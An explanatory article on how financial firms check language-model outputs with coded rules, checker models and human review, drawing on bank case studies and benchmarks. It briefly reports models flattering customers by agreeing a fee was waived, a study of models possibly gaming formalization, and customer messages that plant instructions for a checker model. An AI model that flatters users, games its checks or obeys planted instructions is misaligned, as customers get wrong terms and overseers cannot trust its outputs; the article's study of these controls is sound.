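# Layered checks on language model outputs in financial software: fixed rules, checker models and human review

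## How checks are layered around a language model in a financial firm

Banks, brokers and payment firms use language models to answer customers, pull figures out of documents, sort cases and, at a few firms, start payments. Most of the output is right, but the errors look much like the correct output, so firms check it before it reaches a customer, a ledger or a regulator. The checks include rules in ordinary code, second models that evaluate the first model's output, and human review at set points.

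### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident falsehoods to the way developers train and grade models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It learns grammar and spelling well because they recur throughout that text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model produces a plausible date instead. They prove that, in a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses therefore outranks one that abstains, and developers select models partly by rank.

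A customer's loan balance is an extreme case of a one-off fact because it should not appear in any training text, so the bank has to supply the record along with the question. This helps a great deal, but the model can still make mistakes. An earlier version of the argument, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), explicitly covers models that search and retrieve. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on US company filings, catalogues errors in answers about financial documents. The model may take the figure from the wrong quarter or company, misstate its units, or put correct inputs into the wrong formula.

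Wrong reasons and wrong promises have similar causes. A letter declining a loan needs a reason, and a model can supply a plausible one that appears nowhere in the file. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and developers tune models towards the answers raters prefer. A model may therefore agree with a customer who insists that somebody already waived the late fee.

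How much an error in a model's output matters depends on where the output goes. An analyst who finds a wrong figure in an internal draft can correct it before anyone acts on it. But a payment moves money, a credit decision changes what someone can borrow, and a customer may act on a letter before the firm can correct it. Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose customers make transfers by typing requests in a chat, sets a stricter limit on hallucinations (invented or unsupported content) for payments than for general questions. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bank allows a hallucination rate of up to 0.5% in payments and up to 2% in answers to general questions.

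### One request, from message to log

The example from here on is an imaginary bank whose system drafts 10,000 replies a day to customers asking about their loan accounts. Suppose 2% of the drafts, or 200 a day, contain a material error, meaning a mistake that would change what the customer pays, owes or decides. Today, one customer asks what it would cost to pay off her car loan on 30 June and whether the bank charges a fee for early repayment.

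Her message first goes through an input guardrail. A guardrail is any check that runs outside the drafting model and can block, change or reroute its input or output. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NatWest, a British bank, puts input guardrails around a chat system that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed transactions. A commercial filter screens out harmful and manipulative text, and the bank's own controls block questions about internal processes and messages that are not in English. A separate model looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs that customer to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line.

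Software then fetches the balance, interest rate, contract and fee schedule. At Ryt Bank, the component that answers general questions first rewrites a vague message so that it stands alone. For example, it turns "How many can I save?" into a question about how many favourite payees a customer can save. It then searches a library of bank documents and ranks the results. Chua and colleagues found that most of the hallucinations in the bank's production logs came from this component, in cases where it had too little context. If the software retrieves the wrong customer's contract, a later check that compares the draft with that contract will miss the error because the two match.

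After the language model writes the reply, fixed rules check it. A fixed rule is a check in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. Here the code might recompute the payoff amount from the ledger and reject any draft with a different number. Ryt Bank's code checks that a transfer request has, for example, a non-zero amount and a valid bank name. The bank's back-end systems then check the balance, apply transaction limits and screen for money laundering.

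Exceptions make fixed rules harder to write correctly. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests models in a simulated retail bank whose manual sets a higher refund limit for business accounts and exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts from screening. If a programmer codes the standard refund limit but forgets the higher one for business accounts, the rule will block every valid business refund above the standard limit.

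Code is bad at catching errors in wording, such as a draft stating that a fee "applies" when the contract reads "may apply". For these, the bank can use a checker model, which classifies, scores or criticises another model's output. Checker models are usually used for grounding checks, which test whether the supplied records support each claim in the draft. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the instructions for one such checker, built for summaries of financial texts. The checker receives the source text, a list of key facts and the summary, and looks for ten kinds of error, including swapped entities, dropped negations, invented causes and omitted qualifiers. It returns a yes-or-no flag, a severity rating and an explanation for each claim. The developers run the checker twice and treat the summary as faulty if either run flags it.

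Once a check flags a draft, the system needs a way to decide what to do with it. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's guardrail system, in which detectors run in parallel and a separate policy component collects their findings and decides whether to pass, mask or block the text. Many checkers produce a score, and the firm sets a threshold, the score at which a draft goes out, stops, or goes to a person. Escalation means sending a case to a person with the information needed to decide it. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* describes a bank that used a model to assess whether information found in a background check concerned the right customer. The model could answer "relevant", "irrelevant" or "not sure", but its "not sure" answers were unreliable. The bank added an uncertainty threshold that sent ambiguous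 cases to compliance staff, then used their decisions to refine the model.

If the car-loan reply reaches a reviewer, she sees the draft, the flag and the records, then approves, edits or rejects the reply. This arrangement, in which a person approves the output before it takes effect, is called human-in-the-loop. Chua and colleagues use the same term for a step in which the customer approves, declines or edits a transfer. A customer can confirm a payee and an amount, but not a payoff figure that only the bank can calculate.

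In the last step, the system logs the message, the records it used, the draft, each check's result and the human decision, so that the firm can later show what happened. This log is the audit trail, and the firm keeps part of it to meet legal duties. Engineers also use it for everyday debugging. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper about a customer-service system, describes engineers using such records to find whether a bad reply came from retrieval, a rule or the final choice of answer, instead of blaming the model every time.

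### Before release and after it

All the checks on the car-loan reply run before it goes out. Other checks run later, usually on a sample. For example, each week someone might compare a few hundred sent replies with the loan records. The practice is older than language models. In a guide for bank directors, the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, asks whether the bank has an appropriate sample of transactions independently verified. A later check is too late to help the customer who already has the reply, but the firm can use it to count the errors that earlier checks missed. In the system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes, stored records from live conversations go into review queues and sets of past cases for replay. The records never change the live rules directly, so every change stays visible and reversible. Human-on-the-loop supervision falls between the checks before release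 and those after it. A person watches the running system and has the authority and the practical means to intervene.

Banks already call these preventive and detective controls. Citigroup used those terms after an error that involved no language model. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that in April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. Citi said that its detective controls had worked and that its preventive controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank.

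### One person prepares, another approves

Human review of model output is based on the control that Citi's second official was carrying out, in which one person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it. The OCC's guide describes the wider principle of segregation of duties, under which different people authorise transactions, record them and hold the assets, so that nobody can both commit an irregularity and hide it. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires the same thing, which it calls the "four-eyes" principle, and lists cross-checking and double signatures among its forms.

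When a bank adds a language model, the model takes over the preparer's role and an employee remains the approver. Separating these roles works less than perfectly with a model. The separation protects against fraud largely because a thief needs an accomplice, but it catches honest mistakes only if the approver notices them. The OCC's 2001 handbook *Internal Control* warns that even well-trained staff become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused". A human preparer can also tell the approver that a case was awkward, but a model's draft may give no hint of this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) put each financial question to a model eight times and used the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. It argues that wrong answers repeated nearly every time will get past both automated filters and human readers.

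### Counting right and wrong flags

Any check on the 10,000 replies, whether code, model or person, sorts them into four groups.

| | The check flags the reply | The check lets the reply through |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply contains a material error** | True positive: the bank catches the error | False negative, or miss: the error reaches the customer |
| **The reply is correct** | False positive: a good reply waits, or someone reviews it for nothing | True negative: a good reply goes out |

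Recall is the share of wrong replies that the check flags (true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives). Precision is the share of flagged replies that are wrong (true positives divided by true positives plus false positives). A bank can raise recall by flagging replies more freely, but this usually lowers precision.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be very misleading when errors are rare. A check that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the loan replies and would catch none of the 200 errors. For NatWest, Atreya and colleagues report that their output guardrails identified hallucinated content with more than 95% accuracy on a test set of good and bad responses. That is encouraging, but it does not give the share of bad replies that the guardrails would stop in live traffic. For the decision to hand a customer over to staff, they report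 precision and recall both above 90% in tests.

Precision also changes when a check moves from testing to real use. DeLuca and colleagues measured the precision of an IBM detector for text about self-harm at 96% on test data. On public contributions to an open-source project, the detector still caught every case, but its precision fell to between 30% and 38%, even though its false positive rate dropped from 2% to around 0.3% or less. Genuine cases were so rare among the contributions that even a few false alarms outnumbered them.

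### Which layer should carry the weight

One view is that code should make any decision that can be written as a rule. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in financial statements, cites a proposal to keep the figures in a fixed ledger and not use language models for arithmetic at all.

Others favor having a second model check the first, because only a model can judge free text as fast as another model produces it. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority plans to look further into this approach, which it calls "A.I. vs A.I."

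A third position is that a person should approve anything with real consequences before it takes effect. *FinGround* (2026) checks each claim in an answer against its sources, but it caught only 71.4% of false figures within 5% of the true value. It recommends that people verify every number where small errors matter.

The remaining view would release most output without individual approval, monitor errors, complaints and losses, and hold a named person accountable for the results.

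Most firms combine these checks. Ryt Bank applies coded validation, model guardrails and a confirmation step to the same transfer. *AllPath* (2026), an account of one person's trading agent on a practice brokerage account, concludes that no single verifier covers everything the agent does. The dispute is over which layer to rely on most, and it comes up at the loan bank whenever the layers disagree. For example, the code passes the payoff figure, but the checker model flags the sentence about the fee, and a reviewer with forty more drafts waiting has to decide whether to send the reply.

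## The case for fixed rules that decide outside the model

The bank could handle payoff quotes by putting its loan policy in the model's instructions. People who favour fixed rules object that the same model would then interpret the policy, apply it and explain how it complied. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), a paper from Santander's AI Lab, examines a model that must give a reason when it hands a difficult case to a person. One of its reasons began, "The case requires further review due to the complexity of the situation." This would satisfy a policy that requires a written reason, but the reviewer would not learn what is missing from the file or what would settle the case.

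Advocates of fixed rules would take away from the model every decision that structured data can settle. For example, ordinary code can calculate a payoff figure from the balance, the interest rate, the date and the fee schedule. The bank can test that code before release, and a persistent customer cannot change its result by arguing. Writing the policy in formal notation is not enough by itself. *VERAFI* (2025), a design for a financial agent, translates policies into logic but puts that logic in the prompt as guidance, so the model still decides whether to follow it.

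In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) built synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions to measure what happens as the list of rules grows. When code chose each question and a model only judged the individual answers, all 770 runs ended in the right decision. A model that applied the same rules alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe.

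When there are few rules, accuracy is a weak reason to prefer code. On an easy review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than half as much as the combined system. A bank might still want code there, because code can guarantee that a refund above a set limit never goes out, which a model's good test score cannot.

### Checking form and figures

The simplest rules check an output's format. A schema lists the fields that the output must contain and the type of value in each, such as a number for the payoff amount and a date for the payoff date. Schema validation rejects any output that does not match the schema. Constrained decoding prevents mismatches as the model writes by blocking any next piece of text that would break the schema.

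Downstream programs need well-formed records, but a well-formed record can still hold the wrong amount. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them source texts, questions and schemas. The outputs nearly always fitted the schema, yet the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text and 67.2% on text taken from scanned documents. Exact matching is strict ("United States" fails where the answer is "American"), and newer models may do better. But a customer needs a payoff figure to be exactly right.

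*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much constrained decoding helps with tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software. For the small model Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by 5.5 points. For Llama and Mistral models that already produced well-formed calls, it did not improve correctness. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites work on models with under 3 billion parameters in which forcing outputs to fit a schema made them all valid but lowered the accuracy of the answers. The cited work recommends counting valid but wrong outputs separately.

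Recomputing the payoff from the ledger would catch a wrong amount, but the bank can also keep the model from writing the amount at all. Handschuh and colleagues describe a way to do this. The model receives the type of amount, such as an application fee, but not the figure. It returns the words that go before and after the amount, and code inserts the amount between them. The code also rejects any wording that contains a digit, which stops the model from adding another number unless it spells the number out in words. In a related hackathon system for generating civil-protection alerts, a small model filled slots that code had built. The official term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the model translated freely.

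Range checks are cruder. They reject values outside plausible limits, such as a payoff larger than the original loan. A range check would have rejected Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, but it cannot catch a payoff that is $75 too low. Reconciliation can catch that error because it compares the figure with an independent record. Gattu's *Preventing LLM Hallucinations in High-Stakes Banking Operations* sketches both checks in sample code for regulatory reports. The code stops a report if an exposure is above the maximum limit, and sends it to a person if the capital tier does not match the verified record.

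### Limits and gates

When a model can start a payment or refund, a rule can check the request before it reaches the payment software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product for such checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent (a model that acts through other software) and tests it against rules kept outside the agent's code. Staff can write a rule in plain English, and the service converts it into Cedar, AWS's permissions language.

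According to AWS's documentation, such a rule can use no context beyond the input of the request itself. A $200 limit therefore stops a single refund of $900 but not five refunds of $180. In August AWS announced rules that cover a sequence of actions. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), a repost of the announcement, lists rate limits, time windows, required earlier steps and escalation triggers.

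US brokers must already apply fixed limits to orders under the market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5. As Rashie (2026) describes it in *Type-Checked Compliance*, the rule requires them to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look erroneous in price or size. Rashie argues that using a model as the filter would break the rule even if the model blocked 99.9% of bad trades. That reads a lot into the rule, which, as Rashie quotes it, requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. Human-written code has bugs too. But a numerical threshold is easy to code, so a broker gains little by using a model to apply it.

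A hard gate goes further than a limit because it decides the case. In the Santander system, seven gates run before the model call. One declines any case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag. Another escalates any case above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. If a gate fires, its decision stands whatever the model would have written. An eighth gate runs after the call and overrides the model when the file's completeness score is below 0.3. It escalates the case if the risk score is above 0.7 and defers it otherwise.

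### Checking statements with formal logic

A payoff amount is easy to check against a ledger, but a sentence such as "you can have a refund because we denied you boarding" is harder to check because the answer depends on how several written rules interact. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, try to test such sentences with formal logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how they work.

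Before deployment, language models turn a policy document into logical rules and a list of variables, which experts can correct. When a chatbot produces an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, all three translations must agree. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then checks the conclusion against the rules and premises. The answer is "valid" if the conclusion follows from them and "invalid" if it contradicts them. If the conclusion is consistent with them but does not follow, the solver gives one scenario in which it is true and another in which it is false.

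A solver can catch errors that a fluent reader misses. In one example, a chatbot told a senior with $35.40 that she could not afford a park ticket. The solver found a combination of discounted credits and cash that would cost her about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer.

An and colleagues ran the check three times on each of 563 answers about policy documents. They made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones. The check approved wrong answers in 10 of 558 verdicts, but it approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 (14.9%). Its overall accuracy was 42.4%.

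AWS advertises a much higher number, "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still gave 99% in June. The nearest figure in the paper is 99.4% for "soundness", which is the share of all verdicts that were not wrong approvals. A check that never approved anything would score 100% on that measure. The check in the paper gave 179 approvals, and 5.6% of them were wrong.

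At these rates, the loan bank's check would hold back about 196 of its 200 wrong replies each day, along with about 8,300 of its 9,800 good ones. Requiring three translations to agree also greatly reduces wrong approvals. With a single translation, the check approved 27 wrong answers and confirmed 28.0% of correct ones. A panel of three language models that judged the answers directly, without using formal logic, did about as well, approving 30 wrong answers and confirming 32.4% of correct ones.

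Those tests used rules that nobody had corrected. For Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours revising the rules. With the revised rules, the check approved none of 18 wrong statements and confirmed 20 of 44 correct ones, up from 11 before the revision. A firm can also send a held answer back to the chatbot with the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%, though the same check decided which answers were valid. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, a delay that matters less for a letter than for a live chat.

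In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS announced tools for improving a policy's rules with less manual effort, and acknowledged that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

### Writing a rule for payoff quotes

Suppose the loan bank's policy says, "A payoff quote must state the full amount that will close the loan on the date the customer names." A programmer cannot code that until the policy also specifies which interest to include, where the balance comes from and what happens if the draft is wrong.

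| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Any draft that quotes a payoff amount |
| Test | Amount = principal + daily interest × days from last payment to payoff date + fees due on that date |
| Data source | Ledger for principal, rate and last payment; the customer's signed contract for fees |
| Tolerance | 1 cent |
| Severity | Critical, because an error changes what the customer pays |
| Action on failure | Block the draft and send both figures to loan servicing |
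| Action if data is missing | Hold the draft for staff |
| Owner | Head of loan servicing |
| Version | 2.1, in force from 1 June |

The customer who wants to repay on 30 June owes $14,600 in principal at 6% a year, which adds $2.40 in interest a day. Her last payment posted on 10 June, so she owes $48 in interest for 20 days. Under her contract, she also owes a $75 fee for repaying before the loan's second anniversary on 5 July. The right quote is $14,723.00.

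The tolerance is a cent because daily interest on most loans does not come out in whole cents. A tolerance of $5 would let through a quote that is a day's interest short. The test cases should include that mistake and others a model or programmer could plausibly make.

| Draft | Expected result |
|---|---|
| $14,723.00 on 30 June | Pass |
| $14,648.00 on 30 June (fee left out) | Block |
| $14,720.60 on 30 June (one day's interest left out) | Block |
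| $14,660.00 on 5 July (fee no longer due) | Pass |
| "About $14,700" on 30 June | Block |
| $14,723.00 on 30 June, but the ledger does not respond | Hold for staff |

Handschuh and colleagues insist that a system distinguish a failed model call from an unclear answer. They found a hackathon project whose code recorded "yes" whenever it couldn't reach the model.

The rule also has to find the payoff amount in the draft. If the draft mentions a monthly instalment too, code may pick the wrong number. The bank can avoid this by making the model put the payoff amount in a separate field. For rules that require interpreting the text, *SCOPE* (2026) compiles a written policy into a program in which small models make narrow judgements, such as whether a draft mentions a fee, and code combines their answers.

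Whenever someone changes the rule, the bank should rerun every test and save the changed rule as a new version, so the audit trail shows which version approved a given reply. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a similar routine for logical policies. The service links each rule to the sentence it came from, the customer runs tests, and the deployed version cannot be changed.

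### How rules go wrong

Rules that are sensible separately can conflict. The Santander gates run in order, and the first one that matches decides the outcome. A $2 million case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score of 0.8 matches the gate for large amounts first, so it goes to a person. A $900,000 case with the same flag and score doesn't match that gate, and a later one declines it outright. Perhaps the designers wanted a person to review large cases, but the rules include no reason for this order.

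Exceptions cause similar trouble. The Ryanair policy that An and colleagues studied first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then grants them to some of those passengers, including those denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both passages into absolute rules, so the solver reported that a passenger denied boarding was logically impossible. It also identified the two conflicting rules, which made the fault easy to find. Another passage offered a possible refund after a five-hour delay but did not make clear whether someone who flew anyway could claim it, which the airline has to decide before anyone can code the rule.

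A correct rule can also become wrong later. If in September the loan bank drops its early-repayment fee for new loans, a rule that reads the current fee schedule will start approving quotes with no fee for customers whose older contracts still include one. The payoff rule therefore reads the signed contract, and the tests should include an older contract.

The hardest fault to spot is a rule that runs correctly but encodes the wrong policy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested models that translated 303 reasoning problems into the proof language Lean and then proved the answers. It found no systematic cheating when a model did both steps together, but it warns of an "illusion of correctness", since a proof can be valid for a mistranslated problem. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett look for mistranslations by translating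 the formal rule back into English, formalising that English again, and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Disagreement points to the step that failed, but agreement is weaker evidence because the same misreading could persist through every step.

People who review rules need help too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gave 41 practitioners a tool that describes in plain language which requests a policy allows. On the hardest task, the tool raised the share of faults they found by more than 50 percentage points.

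Fixed rules can be too strict or have no effect. Handschuh and colleagues required a small model to support each extracted value with an exact quotation, and accuracy fell from 60% to 45% because the rule rejected correct values. They also describe the "decorative check", where the system records the result but lets the output through anyway. A firm using AWS's logic checks could make this mistake, because the service only returns findings and the firm's own software has to block the reply.

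### The Santander experiment

In May 2026, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González published the most direct test of this view in a banking setting. They generated 300 synthetic cases, 60 each on credit approval, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering reviews and concentration risk. Each case had a risk score, a completeness score, an amount and up to five regulatory flags. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case, and give its reasons.

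The study compared two regimes. In the first, the model received the policy as text and applied it alone. The second added the eight gates and three other controls. One rejected very short or repetitive arguments and escalated the case after two failed retries. Another generated three candidate decisions before the model scored them, so the model could not leave an option out. The third hid the random seed for those candidates until scoring was over.

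Both regimes ran under four conditions: the baseline, slightly raised risk scores, missing information, and cases moved close to the gates' thresholds. The runs produced 2,400 decisions in total.

The main measure of the reasons given for deferring was the share of empty deferrals. A checklist scored each deferral from 0 to 1 for specificity and again for explanation, and a deferral counted as empty if either score was below 0.3. For example, naming one of the case's regulatory flags earned 0.20 for specificity, and writing more than 30 words earned 0.10. The deferral about "the complexity of the situation" got 0.25 for its vague mention of risk and its length.

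For the decisions themselves, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. With two possible answers, and the four counts of true and false positives and negatives, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A score of 1 means every decision matches the reference answer, and 0 means no better than chance. The loan check that never flags anything is 98% accurate but scores 0 by convention. The coefficient works similarly with five possible decisions.

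| Condition | Empty deferrals, text only | Empty deferrals, with controls | MCC, text only | MCC, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.3% | 7.4% | 0.433 | 0.884 |
| Raised risk scores | 50.0% | 13.5% | 0.437 | 0.830 |
| Missing information | 45.3% | 8.8% | 0.204 | 0.285 |
| Near thresholds | 46.5% | 25.6% | 0.294 | 0.534 |

The fall in empty deferrals comes mostly from how the researchers scored them. When a gate deferred a case, software filled in a template, and the researchers gave every template full marks without applying the checklist. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote itself were empty, no better than under the text-only policy. The overall rate was 7.4%, so templates must have made up about four-fifths of all deferrals.

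The templates are clearer than the model's prose, but they may not deserve full marks. One states that a completeness score of 0.112 is below the required 0.15 and that more documentation could raise it, but a reviewer would still have to work out which document is missing.

The baseline comparison also rests on very few deferrals. The text-only figure of 27.3% has a wide margin of error and would match 3 empty deferrals out of 11. The difference in empty deferrals was not statistically significant in this comparison (p = 0.162) and was significant only when information was missing.

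The rise in the Matthews correlation is statistically solid but hard to interpret, because the researchers produced the reference answers with scoring rules that use the same data as the gates: risk, flags and completeness. Rules tend to agree with answers produced by similar rules. Experienced bankers might have decided some cases differently, especially since the researchers classed about 60% of the cases as ambiguous.

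The gates cannot explain the whole rise in accuracy from 42.2% to 90.9%. They decided 32.7% of the baseline cases, so even if the model alone had got all of those wrong, at least 16 of the 48.7 percentage points gained must have come from cases that the model still decided. One of the other controls may have helped a good deal. The researchers tested the system with individual controls disabled, but they never disabled the gates as a group, and they reported the effects on the quality of the reasons and the stability of decisions, not on accuracy.

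When information was missing, the correlation fell to 0.285 and accuracy to 38.8%. The researchers emphasise that deferrals remained informative. A simpler explanation is that the stress test roughly halved the average completeness score, from 0.52 to about 0.26, which is below the 0.3 at which the last gate overrides the model. Many cases would then have become deferrals or escalations whatever the model decided. The reference answers were set before the information was removed, so a sensible deferral could count as an error. Some of the drop is therefore an artefact of the test. But the test also deleted regulatory flags at random, and a gate that checks for a sanctions flag can't trigger if that flag has been deleted.

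The researchers also reworded each case without changing its numbers. The decision changed in 33.3% of cases under the text-only policy and in 26.0% with the controls. Rewording cannot affect a gate, so all the changes with the controls came from the cases left to the model, about 39% of which changed. The experiment gives good reason to let code decide the clear cases, but little reason to expect that the model will explain the remaining ones any better.

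### Correct figures, misleading replies

Suppose the bank tells its loan customer that closing the loan on 30 June will cost $14,723.00, including a $75 early-repayment fee. Every figure is right and the reply passes the payoff rule, but it omits that the fee disappears on 5 July. If she waited until then, she would pay $12 more in interest but avoid the $75 fee.

The wording can also mislead. If the draft tells her that a $75 fee "may" apply, she will probably think she might avoid it on 30 June, when she cannot. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, show that checks based on formal logic miss this kind of error. "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" logically implies that they may go up 10%, but a reader who sees only "may" infers that they may not. Chan and colleagues suggest asking a language model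 to list what a reader would conclude from a statement, then checking those conclusions against the facts, though they accept that the model may invent some of the conclusions.

The same limit applies to actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested rules in a simulated society of agents and found that blocking forbidden actions at the point of interaction worked best. The rules could not catch harm that depends on how a permitted action is interpreted. Handschuh and colleagues argue that no check of a reply alone can detect one that is plausible but wrong, and recommend using source documents, a second reader or a person. The bank could add a rule that flags any payoff quote dated shortly before a fee expires, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

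## The case for a second model that checks the first

People who favour checker models point to errors that fixed rules miss, such as the misleading "may" and the failure to mention the end of the $75 fee. They argue that most errors in ordinary prose are errors of meaning. A checker model can read the reply and the contract and answer a plain-English question about them, such as "Does the reply leave out anything that would change when the customer pays?", even in a case that nobody foresaw.

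Simpler automatic measures are not an adequate substitute for a checker model. In trials run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), one bank tuned a model to draft reports of suspected money laundering. It scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. After training on 1,000 sample narratives, both scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. The drafts clearly read more like the experts' reports. But a draft with one wrong amount or one missing "not" would score almost the same as a perfect one.

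Staff could catch many such errors by reading the replies, but reading 10,000 a day at two minutes each would take 333 hours, the full working day of more than 40 people. Reading a sample would protect only the customers whose replies were in it. The HKMA's report on the trials mentions a tuned model that analysed every case narrative, whereas traditional sampling had covered only a fraction of them.

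### The Hong Kong trials

The HKMA's trials take place in a sandbox, a controlled environment where banks test systems and get feedback from their supervisor. The first round covered 15 uses from 10 banks, and the HKMA published its report on them in October 2025. The report describes "LLM as a judge", in which one language model grades another's output. The developer defines the criteria, puts them in a prompt with a scoring guide, and collects the scores. In the sample prompt, the judge's task is to rate a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 on fairness, stereotyping and inclusivity, with a short reason for each score.

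The HKMA advises developers to average these scores over all the test cases and look into particular failures. This can improve a chatbot before launch, but it does not stop a bad reply from reaching a customer afterwards.

One bank used models in this way to test a chatbot for bias. It wrote pairs of questions that differed in a single demographic attribute, such as age or nationality, and compared the answers. Before scoring, it replaced demographic words in the answers with placeholders so they could not influence the result. It then used language models to assess clarity and tone, and older text-similarity measures to check for differences in content. The bank assessed more than 500 results.

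Another bank tuned a small model to find investment opportunities in financial news and used a large model as a judge to compare successive versions on 500 articles. The judge chose the second version's analysis over the first's in 60% of cases. It chose the third version's in over 70% of cases for logic and in 69% for coverage of affected industries. Choosing one analysis over another does not establish that either is right. The bank also measured "hit rates" against a large model's analysis, but the small model had trained on news annotated by a large model, so it could score well by repeating the large model's mistakes. None of the HKMA's worked examples of a judge includes a rate of agreement with human experts.

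The banks tried several ways to reduce hallucinations, including less random settings, further training, supplying the model with retrieved documents, and prompts that limit it to given sources. Some prompts also have the drafting model check its own answer. In one, the model answers from a factsheet and then lists the sentences that support the answer, and one bank put a grounding check into its chatbot's instructions. These prompts are easy to add and probably help, but they rely on the model that made an error to catch it. The HKMA calls prompting "a mitigation, not a guarantee", and the banks recognised that high-stakes uses needed other safeguards.

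HKMA (2025) then made "AI vs AI" a defining theme of the second round, with 27 uses from 20 banks. The theme included automated quality checks on AI output, which are much closer to what the loan bank needs. 卢 (2026) reports in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* that the tests had ended by 15 October 2026 with positive results, and that over 60% of the uses explored agents.

The results that individual banks announced do not measure how well one model catches errors in another's text. Ping An Digital Bank (2026) uses the term "A.I. vs A.I." for a system that detects forged faces in customers' selfies, with accuracy above 96%. HSBC tested sign-language translation and the detection of faked photos and documents. According to 信報財經新聞's *工銀亞洲展示三大智能應用成果*, ICBC (Asia) presented tools for debt collection, money-laundering reviews and traders' risk queries.

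Hang Seng Bank has the most relevant plan. 信報財經新聞's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++* describes an "AI reviewer" that would check each chatbot reply for accuracy, tone and compliance before the customer receives it. The bank will test the reviewer in a follow-on programme that the HKMA runs with the securities, insurance and pensions regulators. Marketing-Interactive reports that Hang Seng has also sought technology ventures to work on such a checker. The pilot will use public or synthetic data, so even a good result would not show how the reviewer handles real customers' messages.

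### How to build a checker

The cheapest checker is a small classifier that sorts text into fixed categories. Developers list harms, such as threats, abuse or leaked account numbers, and people label thousands of examples. Developers train the classifier on most of these examples, tune it on a second portion and test it on a third that it has never seen. The Hong Kong banks typically split their data 70-20-10 or 80-10-10 among these three uses. The classifier returns a score for each category and is fast enough to run on every message. But no list of harms includes a polite, false promise to waive a fee, so the classifier will let it through.

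A general model with a written policy can cover more. It receives the policy, the customer's message, the records and the draft, and returns a verdict on each criterion in a format that code can read. The bank can change the policy by editing a page of text. But the verdict may depend on the policy's wording or on what else is in the input. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026), a paper from eBay, cites research in which checkers' verdicts shifted once the input included retrieved documents. A customer's message may also contain instructions meant for the checker, which is why the HKMA's report advises strict separation between system instructions, retrieved text and user input.

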